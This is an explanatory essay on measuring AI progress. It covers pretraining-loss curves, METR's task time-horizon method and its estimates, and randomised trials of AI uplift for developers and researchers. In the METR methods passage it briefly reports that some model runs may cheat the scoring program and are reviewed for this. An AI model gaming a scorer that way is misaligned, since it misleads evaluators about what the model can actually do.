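Pretraining loss comes closer to a fixed measure. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Measuring it requires only text that the model has not seen, without any exam questions, and the loss can keep falling until the model predicts the text as well as possible.

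In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that loss is the key measure of progress in AI. According to Pachocki, the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or equivalently, to compress) a very large body of data. In November 2026 he published OpenAI's measurements for 13 models, though companies normally keep such measurements secret. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, OpenAI chose this code because it is not public, so the models cannot have trained on it.

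*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

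The decline was very uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

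Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that the curve confirms pretraining still yields gains. That looks right for 2026, but people who thought in 2024 or 2025 that pretraining had stalled were close to right about the models OpenAI was releasing then. Efficiency can also improve while the curve stays flat, if a company uses better methods to build a cheaper model with the same loss instead of a better one at the same cost.

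Two weeks later, Anthropic published its own curve, which starts with the first Claude model of 2023 and also shows loss falling over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, describes three unreleased models at the end of the curve, from August, September and November 2026. The last has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their loss values.

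### How far to trust the loss curves

Several technical details could have affected the shape of OpenAI's curve, including a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two equally good models might each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but the one that reads it as 110 tokens has a loss of 0.91 per token, and the one that reads it as 100 longer tokens has a loss of 1.00. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, and so longer tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch. If they do not, the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides some real improvement.

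The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent drop is partly an artefact, because newer models train on more code and so would get better at predicting OpenAI's code even without a general improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the extra code explains the drop, and some indirect evidence supports this doubt. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on all three rose and fell together, though OpenAI may have changed its mix of data more than the developers of these models did.

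On the capability index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rate of about 14 or 15 points a year. That is the usual rate for reasoning models, even though OpenAI's loss was falling seven times faster than before. The index may now understate gains because so many of its tests are nearly saturated, or the fall in loss may exaggerate them. Better pretraining may also have made up for smaller gains from RL. The available data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

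### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls training loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But loss is much easier to forecast than the abilities that come with it. After seeing OpenAI's curve, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

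Pachocki wants companies to use loss for more than research. They would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan supports shared measures but lists three drawbacks of using loss for this purpose. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

Training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which is its most important limitation as a measure of progress. The table gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index.

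| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

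The second drawback is that a developer can change the loss by altering the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies to improve their models through RL instead, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

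Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress is not reflected in training loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A regression predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued even if loss had stayed the same. The estimate may be somewhat high, because it includes anything that raises scores over time without lowering loss, such as training towards the tests. It may also not apply to the leading closed models, and is even less likely to apply if companies agreed to hold loss constant.

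### Steady or exponential progress

The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, which means that a leading model's odds of success on a given benchmark have grown roughly exponentially. Those odds, s / (1 − s), equal e^(α(C − D)), so each additional point of ability multiplies them by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the recent gain of 14 points a year multiplies the odds by e^2.8, or about 16. At that rate, a model that scores 20% has a successor that scores 80% a year later, compared with 45% at the older rate of 6 points a year.

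The same slope, α, also affects how long a test stays useful. A score rises from 5% to 95% when ability grows by 5.9 / α points. At 14 points a year, this takes about two years for a test with a slope of 0.2 and one year for a test with a slope of 0.4. FrontierMath's short useful life could therefore reflect a narrow range of difficulty as well as rapid progress.

The index can rise in a straight line while other quantities grow exponentially. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, the horizon would double every ten months if the index rose 6 points a year, and every 4.3 months if it rose 14. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so exponential growth in compute and efficiency should produce a straight line. The straight line is not evidence that returns to those inputs are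 diminishing faster than usual, but sustaining it takes ever larger inputs.

This progress can count as steady or exponential, depending on what one wants to know. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about need not rise linearly with ECI points. The even spacing is also only an assumption, which Lewis compares to the spacing of IQ points. One cannot tell from the index alone whether a model's economic value rises in proportion to its score, doubles every few points, or barely changes until the model is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

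Loss, by contrast, should fall more slowly each year if effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate. In the scaling law for loss, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about the same percentage of the part above the floor E. Suppose that E is 0.5 and that a year of growth lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.80, which removes a quarter of the reducible part. The next two years at the same rate lower it only to 0.725 and then to about 0.67. Even a straight line would mean that effective compute was growing faster than exponentially, and OpenAI's curve has become steeper. Unless that is an artefact of the test text, either the company enlarged its pretraining runs very quickly in 2026 or its methods and data improved much faster than before.

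## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability as the time a person needs for a piece of work. That unit means more to people outside the field than a point on the ECI or a small drop in loss, which helps explain why METR's chart is so widely cited as evidence of fast progress. The chart is also easy to misread, and MIT Technology Review has called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

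### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, starting with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. For example, finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. A computer scores every attempt. For tasks with a range of possible scores, the researchers set a threshold for success.

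METR measures the length of each task by timing paid professionals in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. METR gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asks them to work as fast as they can. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is ∛(1 × 2 × 4), or 2 hours.

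Each AI model then attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools and see the results. METR runs every task six times, with a limit on time and tokens. Software and staff look for runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring program, and several reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

Finally, the analysts fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

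p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Groups of similar tasks get less weight, so a family of crossword puzzles doesn't count as much as the same number of unrelated tasks. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI. But the ECI infers the difficulty of a test from how well AI models do on it, while METR simply uses the logarithm of human time.

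A horizon describes a model together with its scaffold. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. For most models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Reading the curve for GPT-5

METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These two numbers fix the whole curve. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so (25 / 137)^b must equal 1/4. That gives

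b = ln 4 / ln(137 / 25) ≈ 0.81.

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 2^(−0.81), or about 0.57. The curve gives these probabilities:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve is quite shallow, so GPT-5 has some chance of completing tasks far longer than its horizon and still occasionally fails very short ones. Taken literally, the formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures, because a few faulty tasks could change them completely and measuring them properly would require many very short tasks.

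GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one of them may be higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the reason the curve is shallow must therefore be that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the model, rather than that its results vary between attempts at the same task. A user who knows which kinds of task a model can handle could get much more reliable results than the table suggests.

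Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were generally about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that both had grown at similar rates. This is expected if b stays roughly constant, because every horizon is then a fixed multiple of h.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon does not measure how long a model can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer steps and look up fewer things. A model that solves 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row has completed 1,000 one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of the model could have shared the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones.

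The human times also come from people who are new to the project. In a small experiment with problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work by someone who already knew the code. METR suggests comparing a model with a new employee or a freelancer, not an experienced member of the team.

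The tasks used to measure time horizons cover little beyond software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's job for a day.

### The successive estimates

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
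| March 2025, for models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10× | GPT-6 Astra, about a work week |

The figures in the last row come from The Information, a technology news site, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They fit reasonably well with earlier measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September, the horizon grew 3.3-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months.

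Each estimate of the growth rate is higher than the one before, but it is unclear whether progress sped up between the last two. The January estimate had an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, or growth of 4.8× to 10.6× a year. The later estimate of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is just inside that interval. The same underlying rate could have produced both results, especially since METR changed the tasks in between.

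There is better evidence that growth has been faster since 2024 than before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or 3.3×, 3.9× and 6.5× growth a year. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about 10× a year, compared with 3× before 2024. The August post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figures show no such slowdown yet.

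### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, it had very few left. METR's tasks included 19 software problems that would take a person more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was therefore very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the January rate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She also points out that agents had by then built a web browser and a C compiler, very clearly specified projects that would take a person weeks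 or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the time horizon would have suggested.

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That interval overlaps almost entirely with the one for Opus 4.6. The overlap makes it seem less clear than it is which model was better, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusual set of tasks would affect them in similar ways. But the data were too imprecise to determine whether Mythos Preview's horizon was a little longer or several times as long.

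METR's January revision added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228 and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty in the estimate for Opus 4.5, whose upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said it would have to build much longer tasks, and the November update included them.

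Timing people on long tasks takes many hours. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set, and METR estimated the length of the others. In November, most of the human times in the new set were also estimates, according to Faisal. The 2,529 hours of human work behind the original paper would cover only about 63 attempts at a 40-hour task, and many would fail, since only 286 of the paper's 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

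### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats the length of each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider.

Leaving out failed attempts has a larger effect. Suppose a fourth person in the earlier example worked for 8 hours and gave up. The task would have taken that person more than 8 hours, so the geometric mean of all four is at least 2.8 hours instead of 2. In the reanalysis, accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%.

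ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that error alone could put the horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is off by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only a little over five months at the January rate.

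Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose METR labels one-hour tasks correctly but labels 16-hour tasks as 32 hours. A model that progresses from one to the other has gained four doublings, but METR will record five and overstate the rate of doubling by 25%. METR could also understate growth if it gave the hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them unusually quickly and make them look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Most of the long tasks have estimated times, so an error in either direction would now be hard to detect, and it would affect the recent models that people most want to know about.

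### Is a longer task a harder task?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He fitted a spline, a flexible curve, instead of a straight line to the relation between the time people need for a task and how hard it is for AI systems.

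The curve was close to a straight line at most lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Fithian's horizon estimates, which account for the flat stretch, also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit.

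The flat stretch may explain why some of the older estimates are unstable. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of one GPT-4 version's horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both figures are in the range where a small difference in ability produces a large difference in the horizon.

Part of the recent acceleration may reflect where the trend starts. The trend since 2023 begins with GPT-4, at under four minutes, so the models that followed crossed most of the range where horizons grow easily. Comparing only models with horizons above 30 minutes avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the January tasks in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, a doubling roughly every three months. Even at the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled in under five months. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain by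 nearly a factor of two, but the easy range alone probably does not explain the faster growth.

The result supports Lewis's wider objection that equal steps on a capability scale do not necessarily represent equal improvements. Fithian's curve also shows where the steps are unequal, so analysts can correct for the differences.

### Other fields and messier work

METR has repeated the analysis in other fields and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in another field.

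Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, each with a human estimate of how long it takes to fix. Horizons doubled faster on these problems than on METR's tasks. The researchers suspected that the time estimates were too low for the easier problems, which would understate the horizons of early models and steepen the trend.

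Real work is usually messier than a test, so the team rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, limited the model's resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on both, with no sign of a plateau.

If messy work has a horizon f times shorter and the same doubling time T, AI reaches any given horizon on it later by

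delay = T × log₂ f.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even a horizon ten times shorter is only a year behind. This is a strong reason to expect fast progress on ordinary work, but it depends on the two trends staying parallel. METR's experiment covered models up to early 2025, and even its messiest tasks had to be tidy enough for a computer to score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to argue that real horizons are far shorter than METR's trend implies and that the gap is widening.

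How solutions are scored may matter more than the human times. Project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests, either for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that were true at every task length, the 50% horizon would fall to almost nothing, because even a model that always passed the tests would produce acceptable work only half the time. Maintainers probably reject fewer of the very short fixes, so the real effect should be smaller. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

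### Tasks that need judgement

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* argues that for a task that would take a person a month, the most important question is whether there is a test oracle, an automatic way to tell a right result from a wrong one. If there is, the reviewer expects some models to succeed half the time within five years. Real software work often has no test oracle. METR's original tasks all have one, so they are the kind of work where reinforcement learning should bring the fastest gains.

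METR has started to test other kinds of tasks. Its September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, done before the model's release, included a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported on tasks that require judgement and bear on whether AI could automate AI research.

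In one of the November tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Researchers routinely choose what to measure and judge arguments, so these failures matter for any forecast in which AI takes over the whole research process.

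The models had improved noticeably in a year, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated the best models "clearly below the bar". Reaching the bar evidently doesn't make a design good enough for METR to use.

The results show that models are worse at tasks where nobody can say for certain what a good result looks like, but they don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at them. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no unit, so one can't compare their rate of change with a doubling time. There are also only a few judgement tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and wants much more research of this sort.

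Epoch AI found a similar gap with tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index. A pass-or-fail test shows whether a model is good enough yet, but not how much it has improved or how close it is to passing.

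## Controlled experiments on how much AI speeds up work

Tests like METR's mostly measure AI systems working alone, while most people use AI as an assistant. An assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time, or waste it, depending on how long its mistakes take to find and fix. Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or team's work. The people who build AI use these assistants too, so if their uplift is large, AI is already changing how fast AI improves.

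In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets AI, or which tasks they may use it on, so a large enough difference in the results is good evidence that AI caused it. Asking people to estimate their own uplift is simpler but less reliable. *wunan's Shortform* reports that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic gave a median estimate of 2× in November 2025, but also quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's suspicion that such figures are inflated. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is not much better, because keen users may be more productive for other reasons.

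### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR with 16 programmers. All contributed regularly to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, spending about two hours on each and earning $150 an hour. When using AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models.

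Earlier experiments had found that AI helped, but many used artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for instance, reported a 56% speed-up on building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of training data. Field studies of real work had found increases of 14–51% in lines of code, code submissions and similar counts. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define the jobs before the coin flip and then measuring time:

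change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the jobs assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate comes from a regression that corrects for this.

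After the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. They overestimated their speed with AI by about half (1.19 / 0.80 = 1.49). They were reasonably good at judging which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both groups. But the difference AI makes is hard to judge from experience, because nobody does the same job both with and without it. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which may have felt like working faster.

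### Why AI slowed them down

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their own code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needs to know was not written down. The AI tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI-written code. In screen recordings of jobs with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's work and another 4% waiting for it.

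Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown, because developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others. The tasks may have grown when developers could use AI, since they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour. But those who said that AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the rest. These subgroup comparisons are only suggestive because the study had so few developers.

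The headline figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, and it describes one unusual kind of work. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the true effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medicine and economics. With the same AI tools, the results could range from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. METR said its result was consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is much better evidence that programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up than that AI slowed programmers down in general.

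### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were switching to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

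| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers took less time with AI, though neither group's result is statistically distinguishable from no effect. The update calls the returning group's result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes that group's estimate as essentially unchanged, apparently because the 18% was mistaken for another slowdown.

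METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some jobs in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

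Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If the developer submits only the six jobs that AI doesn't speed up, the trial finds no effect. The coin flip still randomizes the submitted jobs correctly, but those jobs no longer represent the developer's work as a whole.

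Even among submitted jobs, the comparison was no longer reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up mainly on the long ones, the remaining jobs made work without AI look faster than it was. Others ran an agent on one job while working on another and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

METR (2026) concluded that its raw estimates were probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Most of these problems do seem to make the estimates too low, but at least one could make them too high. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers were before it existed. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes them 20 hours without AI. If they can finish it in 8 hours with AI,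 a new trial would find a 2.5× speed-up, even though they are no faster than they were in 2024. The trial would correctly measure the effect of taking AI away, but not how much more work gets done than before.

### Comparing two AI models

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR had listed fixed-task experiments among its options in February, and its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November. All participants tried to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active human time. People using Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8× (8 / 4.4).

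This 1.8× figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and the pilot does not show how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the two factors multiply, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, the total for Fable 5 would be below 1.8×.

A large saving in time can also correspond to a fairly small difference in the result, because optimisation tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out. If the script's speed rises with the fourth root of the hours spent on it, working 1.8× faster produces a script that runs only 16% faster after the same number of hours (1.8^0.25 = 1.16). The time saved may be the better measure for a company that needs a particular result by a deadline, but the 16% is more relevant to one that wants the fastest possible script.

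The pilot's task also suits AI far better than the jobs in the 2025 trial did, because a computer can measure the running time after every change and nobody needs years of experience with the code. The 19% slowdown and the 1.8× speed-up shouldn't be read as a trend, since the task, the participants and the comparison all changed. But repeating the same experiment with each new model could show one. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes something similar with 50 tasks that take an average of one hour with AI, and estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 per model, or ten times that for experts in fields like AI research.

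An accidental experiment with the same newer model showed a much smaller benefit. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and during the interruption and found that projects accepted their changes at nearly the same rate, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper. Adopting a coding agent in the first place was associated with a far larger increase in accepted work than upgrading the model.

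The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the Opus 4.6 used in METR's pilot, so the developers may have lost less by switching. The number of accepted changes is a poor measure of their size or difficulty, and it depends on how quickly other people review them. Two and a half weeks may be too short for a drop to show up. Hua's data are observational, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial, but they come from ordinary work instead of a single chosen task.

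### More projects but no more papers

The largest of these trials studied research outside AI. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and colleagues recruited social scientists who did not already use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, these researchers had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

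Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects could still lead to more papers later, or they could leave researchers with more unfinished work. The trial probably understates what the tool does for people who use it, because free access changed behaviour only moderately. In the treated group, 34% used AI to clean data and 42% used it for analysis, compared with 25% and 35% in the control group. If most of the effect came from the few who changed their habits, averaging over all 400 would make it look small. Anthropic sells Claude Code, but a finding of no extra papers does not help it market the product.

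Researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. That difference could just as well come from productive researchers adopting new tools sooner as from the agents themselves. Without the trial, readers might have attributed it to the agents.

Scientists' accounts suggest why early gains from AI might not quickly lead to more publications. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. For a 40-hour week, that would be an uplift of about 1.2× (40 / 33). The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said that AI's output needed substantial checking. The hours saved are self-reported and could be wrong in the same way as the developers' estimates were, but the backlog fits the pattern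 of more projects but no more papers.

### From a task to a research programme

A good trial can measure how much a particular AI tool changes the time particular people need for a defined task. The value of their work can change by a very different amount, partly because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

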